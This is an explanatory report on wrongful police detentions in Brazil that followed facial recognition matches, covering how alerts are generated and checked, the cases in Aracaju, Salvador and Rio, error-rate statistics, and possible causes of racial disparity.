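# Wrongful detentions after facial recognition matches in Brazil, 2023–2024

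## How a camera match becomes a police stop

In April 2024, Military Police officers took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, out of the stands at the Sergipe state football final in Aracaju. They searched him and checked his documents before telling him that the stadium's facial recognition system had confused him with a fugitive, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025).

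Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and measures how similar it is to stored faces. Brazilian police use it mostly to find people with open arrest warrants. States run most of the policing in Brazil. The Military Police, who are not part of the army, patrol streets and stadiums in uniform, while the Civil Police investigate crimes and run the police stations. The state's public security department, the Secretaria da Segurança Pública (SSP), oversees both forces and usually runs the cameras. Some cities have their own systems. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that São Paulo's Smart Sampa has 40,000 cameras and has also led to mistaken arrests. Maia (2026), in *Do banco de dados ao banco dos réus*, gives a national count from O Panóptico, a project that monitors police facial recognition and is run by CESeC, a research centre at Candido Mendes University in Rio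 de Janeiro. The project found 495 public security initiatives, potentially reaching more than 87 million people.

### Two uses at the same stadium

Football grounds use facial recognition in two ways. One is verification, which compares a face with a single stored record. Dawn reports that fans of the São Paulo club Palmeiras take a selfie in an app before the match instead of buying a paper ticket, and the turnstile checks that the face at the gate belongs to the ticket holder. Since July 2025, a federal law has required biometric entry checks at grounds with more than 20,000 seats. A verification error can keep out a fan with a valid ticket or let someone else in on that ticket.

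Identification compares one face with every face on a list. Police use it to look for fugitives by comparing the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist. This is harder than checking a face against a single record, because each additional record is another chance for a passer-by to resemble a stranger. Mistakes are also more serious, because they send police officers after people who have done nothing wrong.

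Fans who agree to a face scan to enter Palmeiras's ground are also checked against police databases of wanted people, according to a caption in Bukedde's *To beat football violence, Brazilian clubs scan every fan*. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition at Brazilian Soccer Stadium Helps Police Arrest 28 Criminals* describes Muralha Paulista, the state security network behind that link. The system misidentified Bastos by pairing him with another person's record, an error unrelated to his right to a seat.

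### Bahia's system

Most public information about the steps between camera and arrest comes from Bahia, Sergipe's far larger neighbour. Bahia was the first Brazilian state to make facial recognition a public security policy, according to Vargas and Ribeiro's *Reconhecimento facial como política de segurança pública no estado da Bahia* (2023). The pilot began in Salvador, the capital, in December 2018 to find people with arrest warrants, missing people and wanted vehicles. The Spanish company Iecisa and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei supplied the system for R$18 million, according to The Intercept's *Bahia is becoming a facial recognition laboratory* (2021).

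Bahia's facial recognition system had its first big test at the 2019 Carnival, which the state's security department presented as a success. In slides for Congress that April, the department listed 152 alerts and 32 people whom officers stopped and took in, one of whom was arrested on a murder warrant (SSP-BA, 2019). The slides don't include the reason for stopping the other 31, who may have been false matches or people whose warrants were no longer valid.

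The state then planned a much bigger network, Vídeo-Polícia Expansão, and put the work out to tender in December 2020. In July 2021 the governor signed a R$665 million deal with the telecoms group Oi and the security firm Avantia to reach 77 more cities. According to Santos Filho's master's dissertation on the project, *Avaliação do “Vídeo-Polícia”* (2024), about 12% of the 8,429 camera points can recognise faces; others read number plates or watch for things like abandoned objects. Alerts go to an operations centre in Salvador and to regional centres around the state. The system is still running. Pimenta's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 6,4 mil foragidos na Bahia* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the SSP credited it with more than 6,400 arrests of fugitives.

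### From the camera to the alert

The process starts with a camera, and where it is placed affects the quality of the images. In a corridor or at a gate, people walk towards the camera one by one in steady light. On an open street or in a packed stadium stand, the camera captures many more faces, but at bad angles and partly hidden. According to Santos Filho, Bahia's tender required accuracy above 90% in controlled settings and only 50% in uncontrolled ones. "Accuracy" could mean the share of people on the watchlist whom the software recognises or the share of alerts that are correct, but either way the state expected much worse results in a crowd.

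Bahia's software can ignore faces below an adjustable image-quality limit. A strict limit discards blurred pictures that might cause a false match, but it also misses some fugitives who never look up. The tender favoured catching people over discarding poor images. It called for cameras that capture at least 30 faces at once, recognition despite beards, and an attempt to recognise even people in dark glasses. It also provided for storing snapshots of faces that matched nobody, so that officers could search them later. The person in the picture cannot see a mistake made at this stage, and the only sign of it, if any, is a poor image next to the alert.

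The software next locates points on the face and works out a string of numbers from them. Two photographs of the same person never give quite the same numbers, because light, angle and age all change the picture. The software therefore scores how close the new numbers are to those of each face on the watchlist, rather than looking for an exact copy. Maia stresses that the result is a statistical comparison between two mathematical descriptions and does not establish who somebody is.

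Bahia's watchlist draws on the BNMP, the national database of arrest warrants and prisoners that the National Council of Justice keeps. Courts enter and update the warrants, but the photographs come from the state's forensic police department, so someone has to attach the right photograph to each warrant. The list includes open warrants from any court in the country, for offences from murder to theft and for unpaid child support. The argument for a long list is that a judge has ordered every one of those arrests and the police should not choose among them. A shorter list, limited to violent crimes, would produce fewer chance resemblances and reserve armed stops for the people most likely to justify them. Errors in the list go unnoticed until someone compares the warrant with the person or with the court's file.

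The system sends an alert when a comparison scores above a set threshold, which in Bahia is 90% similarity. Two photographs of the same person mostly score higher than photographs of two strangers, but the ranges overlap. A fugitive filmed from above at dusk and compared with a ten-year-old photograph may score lower than an innocent man who looks like somebody on the list. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which pair a person with somebody else's record, but it also causes the system to miss more fugitives who were badly filmed. With the same software, cameras and photographs, no threshold eliminates both errors.

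Police who want to find a dangerous man quickly have a reason to lower the threshold and have more operators watch the screens. The case for raising the threshold is stronger at a sports match or street festival, where nearly everybody is innocent. The score measures resemblance on the software's own scale, so a 90% score does not mean a 90% chance that the police have the right person. The number of wrong alerts also depends on how many people walk past and how few of them are on the list.

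### From the alert to the police station

Bahia's SSP says no alert leads straight to an arrest. Santos Filho describes four rounds of checks, but relies largely on the SSP's own documents and managers, so the account is best read as how the process should work.

First, staff at the monitoring centre check the BNMP to see whether the warrant is still valid. A supervisor then compares the faces and decides whether to send officers. This has to happen quickly because a person on foot can be gone in a minute or two. The comparison is hard because the software selects faces that look alike, so the supervisor sees few easy pairs. If the supervisor wrongly dismisses an alert, a fugitive goes free and probably nobody finds out, whereas wrongly accepting one sends officers after the wrong person.

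The nearest officers receive the photograph on a handset and compare it with the person's face before looking at documents. The Intercept describes such a stop in Salvador, involving a young Black administrative assistant whom it calls Davi. Cameras at the Lapa metro station matched his face to that of a wanted man and tracked him past 15 stations, over 22 kilometres, until Military Police officers stopped him at a bus stop. One officer compared the picture on a phone with Davi's face and identity card, and they let him go. The officers caught an error that the camera operators had missed, although the journey was long enough for the operators to check the match again.

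Officers also choose how to approach the person. They can first ask for a name and a document, which is enough to clear up many false matches within minutes. Or they can search or restrain the person first, reasoning that someone wanted for murder may be armed. That argument has some force when the officers have good reason to believe the alert, but it is weaker inside a stadium, where police are at the exits and the suspect is in a numbered seat.

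If the person has no identity document, or it does not settle who they are, the officers take them to a police station. The Rio Times reports a case from the Salvador metro in which officers took a man to a Civil Police centre before staff confirmed his identity and served the warrant. He was the right man, but someone the cameras had confused with him could have been taken there too and held just as long before release. At the station, the Civil Police search again for the warrant and for any order that revokes it. The fourth round of checks is a call, if necessary, to the court that issued the warrant, before the arrest takes effect. The person waits in custody during this check, but skipping it risks jailing someone on an order that a judge has already withdrawn.

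### Three different failures

At least three things can go wrong and lead to a wrongful stop, and they need different fixes. News reports tend to blame "the algorithm" for every such stop.

A false match occurs when the software identifies the wrong person and an operator accepts the result. The error becomes apparent when the name on the person's identity card differs from the name on the warrant. Better photographs, a higher match threshold or a more careful operator would each reduce the number of false matches.

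A correct facial recognition match can still lead to a wrongful detention if the warrant is expired or wrong. Checking the person's identity card makes this worse, because it confirms the name and gives officers a second reason to go ahead. Courts are supposed to enter a counter-warrant in the BNMP when they revoke an arrest order. Pedro Diogo, a lawyer who studies surveillance, told The Intercept that many warrants stay open after they no longer serve any purpose, and that errors in names are common. Changing the match threshold cannot fix problems with warrants. Preventing these detentions requires up-to-date court records and someone to check them before the person is jailed.

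Another failure occurs when officers use force before checking identity. This is a problem of police conduct even when the alert is correct. Bastos was falsely matched and then roughly searched before officers checked any documents. Checking identity is harder when the person isn't carrying a document. Data Privacy Brasil's *Confused with a Criminal by ‘Artificial Intelligence,’ Woman Denounces Racism* reports that Thaís Santos, who was misidentified as a fugitive by cameras at a street festival in Aracaju, did not have her identity card with her when plainclothes officers asked for it. A procedure that relies on the card needs another quick way to establish a person's name.

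### What the two states have put on record

For years, a mistaken stop in Bahia could go unrecorded. Diogo said in 2021 that when Military Police officers noticed an error, they ended the matter on the spot and made no record. The statistics included arrests but omitted most false matches. Rio de Janeiro had a similar weakness. The state's Civil and Military Police each used their own software, with highly flexible protocols for handling the results, according to a report by the news agency Agência Pública that Brasil de Fato carried.

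Bahia formally changed its rule with SSP-BA's *Portaria nº 291 de 12 de dezembro de 2024* (2024), an ordinance on how the police handle alerts about people with open warrants. It names the BNMP as the source of those warrants. For each facial recognition incident the police handle, staff must record the place, the time, a summary, how the alarm closed and how they classify the outcome. This requirement should cover a stop like Davi's. It is less clear whether it also covers an alert that an operator dismisses at the screen, because the ordinance refers to incidents "attended".

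The details are in two annexes, a process map and a standard operating procedure, which the ordinance restricts to members of the state's security system. The whole process is classified as "reserved". The public text contains no threshold, no rule on checking identity before a search and no duty to publish outcomes. Outsiders can learn that a register of mistakes should exist, but they cannot read it or check whether a particular stop followed the procedure.

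Sergipe has published even less. Maia, again citing O Panóptico, lists nine uses of facial recognition there since 2020, mostly in Aracaju but also in smaller towns such as Itabaiana and Moita Bonita, and finds no transparency about their technical parameters. In *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial*, Tajra (2024) reports a detention count from the state that excludes mistaken detentions. The supplier of the equipment at the Aracaju stadium, the threshold it used and any record of an operator checking the alert before officers entered the stands do not appear to be public. Without this information, nobody outside the state government can tell whether Bastos was detained because of a low threshold, a poor watchlist photograph or a hurried check of the alert. The order in which the officers acted after reaching him is much better documented.

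## Mistaken detentions in Sergipe and Bahia, and the official response

Police in Aracaju stopped the wrong woman at a street festival because of a facial recognition alert, and other officers stopped her again about two hours later. Sergipe kept using the system and suspended it only after officers took Bastos out of the stands five months later. Bahia, which has made many more arrests with the technology, has kept expanding it.

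### Thaís Santos, November 2023

Thaís Santos, a 31-year-old Black administrative assistant, had been at the Pré-Caju festival for half an hour when three plainclothes officers approached her and asked for her name and identity card. When she asked who they were, one said he was working undercover and that a surveillance camera had flagged her as a possible fugitive. She had no card with her, but the officers concluded that she was not the woman they wanted, showed her the suspect's photograph and let her go. "She didn't look like me," Santos said, according to a Data Privacy Brasil article that draws on her interview with the newspaper Folha de São Paulo.

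At the second stop, four Military Police officers made Santos put her hands behind her back to be handcuffed. She was crying and told them she had done nothing, and one of them answered that she knew what she had done. They took her to a police van in front of the crowd. Data Privacy Brasil reports that Santos went home distressed and afraid, but not how the officers discovered their mistake.

The SSP's published comments don't explain why the first check didn't prevent the second stop, but there are two likely explanations. The system may have sent a new alert. Clearing Santos changed nothing in the software, so each time she passed a camera, the system compared her face with the same photograph of the fugitive, using the same threshold. A face that has scored above the threshold once could well do so again. Alternatively, the first alert may still have been open, and the second team was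 responding to it without knowing that colleagues had already dealt with it.

The plainclothes officers' finding did not reach the second team, or the second team disregarded it. The system's operators could have prevented a repeat alert by switching off the fugitive's record for the rest of the festival, but then the real fugitive could have walked past unnoticed. They could also have stored Santos's face as a known false match, but that would have put an innocent woman's biometric data into a police system. It would have been simpler to tell the operators and every patrol that officers had checked a woman on this warrant and released her. That would have given the next team a reason to start by questioning her.

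Sergipe's SSP said that facial recognition had flagged "a high similarity" between Santos and someone with an outstanding arrest warrant. It added that the technology is not 100% accurate, "which is why thorough verification is necessary". The reported similarity is compatible with Santos's remark that the suspect looked nothing like her, since the software's score can differ from what a person sees. The point about verification is harder to reconcile with what happened, because the first three officers had already correctly verified her identity without a card. An imperfect match also doesn't explain why the second team restrained her before checking.

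The Military Police's internal affairs division opened an inquiry, and the force promised to review its protocols "to prevent errors in future events". The article was published on 15 November 2023, too early to report the outcome of the inquiry or the review, and it mentions no apology or compensation. Santos called the treatment racist, saying, "I was publicly discriminated against for being poor and Black."

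There may have been a second victim at the same festival. *Surveillance Algorithms*, an undated article on facial recognition in Brazil, describes the detention of Gildeane Taislane Santos, a young Black woman, at Pré-Caju. Military Police officers surrounded her, took her phone, smashed her glass and drove her to a police station, where her parents cleared up the mistake by bringing the identity card she had left at home. "Thaís" could be short for "Taislane", and both women lacked a card. But this account describes one stop instead of two, and the other account mentions no police station or parents. It also places the scene in "another part of Copacabana", which is in Rio de Janeiro, so its details should be treated with caution. The article links to a local news report about a victim of rough policing at Pré-Caju 2023 who made a formal complaint to internal affairs. If Thaís and Santos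 are the same person, she made that complaint as well as speaking to the press.

### João Bastos, April 2024

Officers removed Bastos from the stands of Aracaju's Lourival Baptista stadium in front of other fans, searched him in a room and made him answer several questions to prove his identity, according to The Brasilians' *Risks of Facial Recognition Technologies*, an English version of a report by the state news agency Agência Brasil. Unlike Santos, he had papers with him, and they eventually cleared him, but the officers checked them only after the search and questioning.

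"Detained" is the better English word for what happened to Bastos, though some reports describe him as arrested. Tajra, writing in the legal magazine Consultor Jurídico, uses the Portuguese word *preso*, which can mean anything from caught to imprisoned, but explains that officers took the man to a room for questioning and admitted that they had the wrong person. Police held Bastos against his will because of a false match and released him after checking his identity. Neither account describes him being taken to a police station or a cell. The distinction affects case counts, because a list of "wrongful arrests" can mix people held briefly with people who spent weeks in jail.

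Bastos described on social media what had happened, and the reaction made his case the best known of its kind in Brazil. Neither The Brasilians nor Tajra quotes him, gives a detailed police version, or mentions a lawsuit or compensation. The error does not seem to be in dispute. The officers acknowledged it on the spot, and the SSP later counted the case as an incorrect detention in its figures.

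Governor Fábio Mitidieri then suspended the technology. The Brasilians attributes the decision to the publicity around Bastos, while Tajra links it to both the Bastos error and the one at Pré-Caju. The order of events favours the first explanation. After Santos's detention, the Military Police promised a review and kept using the cameras. The promised review did not prevent officers from searching Bastos in April before they had established his identity. The governor suspended the technology within about a month of that detention, as Tajra reported the suspension on 17 May 2024.

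It is unclear how long the suspension lasted. The Brasilians describes it as a halt to the Military Police's use of the technology, and neither article gives an end date or the conditions for lifting it. Maia's count of nine uses in Sergipe doesn't settle the question, because the halt may not have affected a town's own cameras.

Between July and December 2024, the Federal Public Defender's Office, which provides free legal representation, and CESeC asked Brazil's 26 states and the Federal District about their facial recognition systems. Sergipe was one of four states that did not respond, along with Amazonas, Maranhão and Paraíba.

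### How many people Sergipe detained

The state had given Consultor Jurídico more information that May, telling the magazine that it had made eight detentions with facial recognition, a figure that excluded mistaken ones. The Brasilians, citing news reports from the time of the suspension, gives a total of more than ten.

Tajra counts two mistaken detentions in Sergipe. Adding them back brings the state's figure to ten, slightly below the press total. Reporters may have counted Santos's two stops separately, the two figures may cover different periods, or one of the figures may be wrong.

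Excluding the two people detained by mistake leaves eight detentions and no errors, while including them gives two errors in ten detentions, or 20%. Counting stops instead of people gives three mistakes in eleven, or 27%. One more case either way would change these percentages considerably, so neither is a reliable error rate for the software. Both may also be too low, because the two known errors came to light when Santos and Bastos spoke publicly, and the count would miss anyone whom officers released quietly.

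Some of the eight remaining detentions may also have been wrongful. Tajra notes that the states don't disclose how many of the people they detained stayed in custody. The eight could include someone whom the cameras identified correctly but whose warrant a court had already withdrawn.

### Bahia's mistakes and its expansion

Bahia told Consultor Jurídico that it had arrested 1,547 people using facial recognition since 2019, about 90% of the arrests states reported to the magazine. It gave no error rate. Even a small share of mistaken stops would mean many more mistakes in Bahia than in Sergipe, but there are few public accounts from people stopped by mistake in Bahia.

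Davi, the young man whom cameras followed across Salvador's metro, is one of the few misidentified people whose story has been published. His case dates from 2021 or earlier. He told The Intercept that he had long taken the same metro journey, and that the cameras had filmed him until that day without a false match. The police may have just added a new photograph to the watchlist, or the light and angle that day may have pushed his similarity score over the alert threshold. Either could cause a false match even after months without an alert.

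The officers checked Davi's identity card and released him at the bus stop. The stop frightened him, though its outcome was milder than in either of the Aracaju cases. The Intercept mentions no apology, inquiry or compensation. He would have had trouble seeking any of these, because police at the time kept no record of such stops and he may have had no document showing that officers had stopped him, or why.

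Bahia's government has defended the system mainly by pointing to the fugitives police catch with it. Police first used it to make an arrest on 5 March 2019, when they detained a 19-year-old man at Salvador's Carnival. According to Brasil de Fato, this was the first arrest in Brazil made with facial recognition. Two months later the governor, Rui Costa, said at an event in China that he was very happy with the initial results and wanted to go further. The government later told The Intercept that the technology was "healthy for fighting crime" when police combined it with efficient practices.

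Officials have described the role of human checks in different ways. The SSP says that staff analyse each alert before sending a patrol. Costa, announcing the 2021 expansion, said that police used to identify people by eye and that "now, the system itself identifies criminals". He was promoting a new purchase and may not have been describing the procedure precisely, but the message is unhelpful for patrol officers, whose job at that point is to doubt the match.

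Arrest totals also don't show whether the cameras make Bahia safer. The Intercept compared property crime in several parts of Salvador between 2012, when ordinary video monitoring began there, and 2019. It fell by 84% in Barra, a wealthy district with 34 cameras, but rose by 12.7% in Liberdade and Cidade Nova, which also had 34, and by 144% in Lobato, which had ten. The SSP did not comment on these figures. They are weak evidence either way, because most of the period predates facial recognition and there is no comparison with similar districts without cameras. Thallita Lima, research coordinator of O Panóptico, says in *Surveillance Algorithms* that crime rates in Salvador have not improved and that killings by police have increased.

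*Surveillance Algorithms* cites research by CESeC and Lapin, a Brazilian policy laboratory, which found that more than half of Bahia's facial recognition arrests involved minor crimes. Using the cameras to find a phone thief puts bystanders at the same risk as using them to find a murderer, but the public benefits less from the arrest.

The programme has kept growing despite all this. The system led to 215 captures in its first two and a half years. In August 2024, a few months after Sergipe's suspension, Tribuna da Bahia (2024) described it as constantly expanding and already present in more than 75 municipalities. Correio da Manhã (2025) reported that the system located 2,000 fugitives in about a year, an annual record. *Surveillance Algorithms* puts spending under the current contract at US$126.35 million up to July 2026, for 78 of Bahia's 417 municipalities. Costa had also wanted banks,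 shopping centres and apartment complexes to connect their own cameras, which would add places where a false match could occur.

Bahia's main change to its procedures was Ordinance 291 in December 2024, which followed a working group's review of how police handle alerts. In Article 2, the Secretaria da Segurança Pública da Bahia (2024) states that the process aims for the "rapid and effective" identification and capture of people with open warrants. The article does not list protecting people misidentified by the system as an aim. The new duty to record incidents could still help someone in Davi's position, provided they can obtain the record.

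### Natan Silva in Rio de Janeiro

On 17 April 2024, the same month as the Sergipe final, three Military Police officers entered a clinic in Bonsucesso, in the north of Rio de Janeiro, where Natan Silva, a 24-year-old logistics assistant, was there to see the dentist. The officers asked if he was Natan, if he had his documents and if they could search him. Brasil de Fato carried a report by Agência Pública in which a witness said one officer drew his gun in the waiting room. Tajra describes the detention of a young Black man from the Complexo do Alemão, a nearby group of favelas, in what seems to be the same case.

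Silva handed over his identity card, and he says the officers questioned aloud whether he was the man they wanted. On the stairs, they held a gun at his back and told him there was a warrant for his arrest, then put him in a patrol car. After many phone calls, they let him out onto the pavement, where he started filming while a lawyer friend advised him remotely. The officers eventually showed him the photograph that had prompted the stop, of a man with a head injury who appeared to be inside a police station. Silva said it wasn't him, and after a tense exchange they accepted this. One officer pointed to a camera across from the railway station and said that facial recognition had identified Silva as a criminal.

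Some details don't fit a simple false match. If the software had confused Silva with a fugitive, the alert should have given the officers the fugitive's name, yet they arrived asking for Natan. They also had a photograph of him from about a week earlier, in a football shirt and holding a motorcycle helmet. Someone had apparently connected his face, his name and the wanted man's photograph before that afternoon. Even after accepting that he was not the man in the picture, an officer wanted to take him to the station over a supposed discrepancy in his CPF, the Brazilian taxpayer number. A mix-up in the records would explain these details at least as well as a bad camera match.

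Brasil de Fato quotes the Military Police as saying that their control centre had found no record of the facial recognition system being triggered in Bonsucesso that day. The officers may have been wrong about the source of their information, the alert may have come from another day or another system, or the log may have been incomplete. The force also described a three-step protocol in which staff analyse the video, officers approach the person, and a police station confirms the identity and the warrant. Under this protocol, police should immediately release anyone who has been misidentified.

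Silva refused the lift and later went to the station himself, with legal help. His defender, Karla Romão, found nothing against him on file and asked for a full record of what had happened. According to the police report, the officers did not come to give statements. Silva left with a document, which Davi probably never had. Brasil de Fato mentions no compensation.

His use of his phone matches advice that civil society groups published later, in September 2024. The digital rights organisation Access Now and partners in Argentina and Brazil released a guide for people whom surveillance systems misidentify. According to *Surveillance Algorithms*, it advises them to ask why police are detaining them, identify themselves, get someone to record the scene and tell another person about the mistaken detention. Much of this is difficult for someone whose hands are behind her back, as Santos's were.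 The guide also covers how to seek reparations.

Three of the people in these cases are men (Bastos, Davi and Silva) and three or four are women, so the cases do not support the idea that most people detained by mistake were men. The women are Thaís Santos, two women in Rio mentioned by Brasil de Fato, and Gildeane Santos, if she is a different person from Thaís. The technology wrongly identified one of the Rio women, a Black psychologist, as a criminal. Police held the other on New Year's Eve because the warrant register was out of date. Six or seven cases reported in the press are too few to show the proportion of men and women among everyone police have wrongly stopped.

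## How often the systems err, and whether they err more against Black people

The few stops reported in the press can't show how common such mistakes are. An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by a total, which may be faces scanned, alerts, people stopped or people arrested. Depending on which total is used, the rate can range from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than half. It also matters who counts the mistakes, because police hold the fullest records but have an interest in making the system look good, while researchers and journalists mostly hear of mistakes that victims make public.

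### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A football match has 15,000 spectators, one of whom is a fugitive. The software wrongly matches 1 in every 10,000 innocent spectators with somebody on the watchlist, and it recognises a fugitive 90% of the time. On average it produces 1.5 false alerts (15,000 ÷ 10,000) and 0.9 true ones. About 62% of its alerts would therefore send an officer to the wrong person, even though the seller could truthfully advertise that the software clears 99.99% of innocent people.

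The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many fugitives are in the crowd. With ten fugitives, the same software would produce nine true alerts and still 1.5 false ones, so 14% of its alerts would be wrong. Doubling the watchlist would roughly double the false alerts.

If 10,000 of the spectators are Black and the software errs twice as often with them as with the other 5,000, Black spectators receive 2.0 of the 2.5 false alerts, or 80%. With equal error rates they would receive 67%, because they make up two-thirds of the crowd. A large Black majority among the people wrongly flagged therefore doesn't by itself prove that the software is biased, and a few cases aren't enough to distinguish 67% from 80%. If six people were misidentified, the chance that all of them were Black would be about 9% with equal error rates and 26% with the unequal ones.

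### What the Brazilian figures count

At the 2019 Micareta, an out-of-season carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia's cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. Police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. Two members of the media-rights group Intervozes calculated in Brasil de Fato that more than 96% of the alerts led to no police action. They seem to have counted the warrants and the arrests separately. If the 15 arrests were made under those 18 warrants, as is likely, the figure is 98%.

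Some of the other 885 alerts may have been correct, with the fugitive leaving before officers arrived. But even if all 885 were false matches, the software wrongly flagged only about one face in 1,500. As in the worked example, the error rate can be low per face but very high per alert.

In a test around Rio's Maracanã stadium the same year, Military Police detained 11 people, seven of them wrongly (64%), according to O Panóptico research cited by Brasil de Fato. This is a more serious measure than the error rate for alerts, because each error meant that police detained someone. But 11 detentions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the police have since bought new software.

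*Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a study by members of Rio's Military Police, gives a much fuller count, tracing the outcome of 1,312 alerts in central Rio in 2024. Officers never found the person in 753 cases, and another 58 alerts had no usable image. Officers stopped 501 people and arrested 248 of them. Of the rest, 106 were the wrong person, 139 had no open warrant that the officers could find, and eight went free because Brazilian law restricts arrests around elections.

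The 106 false matches are 8% of the alerts but 21% of the stops. The percentage of stops is more informative, because nobody checked the identity of the people officers did not stop. Another 139 of the people stopped had no warrant against them, so almost half of all those stopped should not have been. The paper attributes many of the false matches to poor photographs and the missing warrants to inconsistent databases.

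In São Paulo, false matches account for 2.3% of stops, roughly a ninth of the rate in central Rio. AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) reports that police had to release more than 8% of the people they detained in the first year of Smart Sampa. The numbers come from two official documents, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* for November 2024 to May 2025 and its *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* for the next six months. Together they list 2,580 stops, 2,351 arrests and 211 people whom officers took to a police station and then released. Of those 211, 141 had outdated warrants, 59 had been falsely matched and 11 had errors in their records.

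| Place and period | Total | Mistakes | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feira de Santana, 2019 | 903 alerts | 885 with no warrant served, not all false matches | 98% | Brasil de Fato |
| Maracanã test, 2019 | 11 people detained | 7 wrongly detained | 64% | Brasil de Fato |
| Central Rio, 2024 | 501 people stopped | 106 false matches | 21% | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Central Rio, 2024 | 501 people stopped | 139 with no warrant found | 28% | Ferreira and colleagues |
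| São Paulo, Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | 2,580 people stopped | 59 false matches | 2.3% | Prefeitura de São Paulo |
| São Paulo, Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | 2,580 people stopped | 141 outdated warrants | 5.5% | Prefeitura de São Paulo |

Part of the gap between the two cities may be real, since São Paulo now requires 92% similarity for an alert and Rio requires 77%, though the two scores may not be on the same scale. Record-keeping may also explain part of it. São Paulo lists only 18 people in a year whom officers released on the spot, while Rio's rules require officers to release a wrongly matched person immediately. Either São Paulo's municipal guards nearly always have to take people to a police station to identify them, or some quick releases are missing from the statistics.

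The city also says that false matches led to no arrests, which it can say because it counts people taken to a station and released separately from people formally arrested. AFP reported that an 80-year-old retiree spent hours in custody in December 2025 because the system had wrongly matched him to a rapist. He wouldn't count as arrested under the city's definition.

Some mistakes may be counted as successes. Miguel (2026), in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*, describes a man whom guards took from a public health clinic on a 2018 warrant. He was already serving his sentence under an open regime, but nobody noticed the error until a judge saw him the next day. Miguel places him among the people with outdated warrants, but that category covers people whom the police released at the station. Since he was held overnight to see a judge, he could easily be in the arrest total instead. The city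 had put his arrest on YouTube, where colleagues saw it while he was applying for a job as a driver. A court later awarded him R$5,000.

São Paulo's two reports also give a rough indication of how a longer watchlist affects false matches. The city raised the threshold from 90% to 92% in early February 2025. Of the 23 false matches in the first six months, 17 apparently came before the change and six after it, which Prefeitura de São Paulo presents as a significant improvement. In the following six months there were 36, all at the stricter threshold. By then the watchlist had grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, and the number of cameras had nearly doubled. The system was therefore making roughly four times as many comparisons, so a rise of about this size would be expected. Arrests grew by 4%, from 1,153 to 1,198, although police may have caught the fugitives who were easiest to find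 in the first months.

O Jacaré reports that CESeC has documented 24 failures of facial recognition across Brazil between 2019 and April 2025. The list must miss the great majority of failures, since police in central Rio recorded 106 false matches in 2024 alone. It is useful for studying what happens to the people affected, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Bahia reported 1,547 arrests from 2019 to May 2024 to Tajra, and Correio da Manhã puts the number of fugitives located in 2025 at about 2,000. The state gives no error count for either figure. São Paulo recorded 2.5 false matches for every 100 arrests, and central Rio recorded 43. If Bahia's ratio fell between those two, roughly 50 to 850 people would have been wrongly stopped there in 2025. That range is too wide to serve as an estimate, but it suggests how much the missing error count matters.

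### The police case for the cameras

Police compare facial recognition with ordinary policing, which also stops innocent people. In central Rio in 2024, patrols from the Segurança Presente programme stopped 53,218 people and made 86 captures or other warrant arrests, about one for every 618 stops. Facial recognition led to one arrest for every two stops. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it is 309 times as effective as the patrols.

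The figure of 309 exaggerates the advantage of alerts because patrol stops and alert stops have different aims. A patrol officer may stop somebody over suspicious behaviour with no fugitive in mind, while an alert supplies a name, a photograph and a location. The comparison also leaves out everyone whose face the cameras scanned to produce those alerts. Still, half of the alert stops ended in an arrest. The paper also argues that an alert gives officers a more objective reason for a stop than their own instinct, which is a serious point in a country where police suspicion falls heavily on Black people. Alerts would reduce the number of innocent people stopped if they replaced ordinary stops, but in central Rio in 2024 police made alert stops in addition to ordinary ones.

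Police in the area served 699 warrants that year, the most in a series going back to 2012, and 248 of those came from facial recognition. The total was only about 96 above the pre-pandemic average of 603 for 2016 to 2019, so police might have caught some of the same people without facial recognition. One year is too short to judge the effect, according to the paper.

Of the 248 people arrested, 42 were wanted for robbery and 13 for homicide or femicide. Another 148 owed child support, which is a civil matter. Warrants for unpaid child support also go out of date easily. They made up 71 of the 141 outdated warrants in São Paulo, so leaving them off the watchlist would have prevented about half of those mistaken detentions.

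In *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* (2026), São Paulo's city government credits Smart Sampa with sending 3,629 fugitives back to prison. It also told AFP that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025, but a fall in one city could have many causes. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, presents a study that tried to account for them using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that received a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. The study found no significant effect on São Paulo's crime indicators from the system, which costs R$10 million a month.

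Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* reports that other O Panóptico research found no significant change in street robberies or attacks on people's lives in Bahia between 2019 and 2022, and a rise in crime during Rio's 2019 pilot. CESeC campaigns against the technology, and there may have been an effect in Bahia too small to detect. But it is up to the governments paying for the cameras to prove that they reduce crime, and arrest totals don't prove that. Santos Filho judged Bahia's system useful and relevant, but was assessing its ability to find wanted people, not its effect on crime.

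### Where a racial disparity could come from

The charge that facial recognition is racist combines four claims, each of which could be true without the others. The software may make more mistakes with Black faces, the watchlist may contain too many Black people, cameras may cover Black neighbourhoods more closely, and officers may treat Black suspects worse. Better software would fix only the first of these problems.

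The statistic most often quoted about the software comes from a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. It reported an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Rápido no Ar describes the higher figure as the error in trying to identify these women, and Brasil de Fato and Miguel also attribute it to facial recognition. But a program can get a woman's gender wrong and still match her correctly to another photograph of herself. The study is good evidence that developers had neglected darker faces, but it does not show that police cameras misidentify a third of Black women.

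In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that, in tests of actual matching, many programs also produced more false matches for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly between programs, and in some of the most accurate it was undetectable. Because the gap depends so heavily on the product, an average from American tests can't be applied to Aracaju or Salvador.

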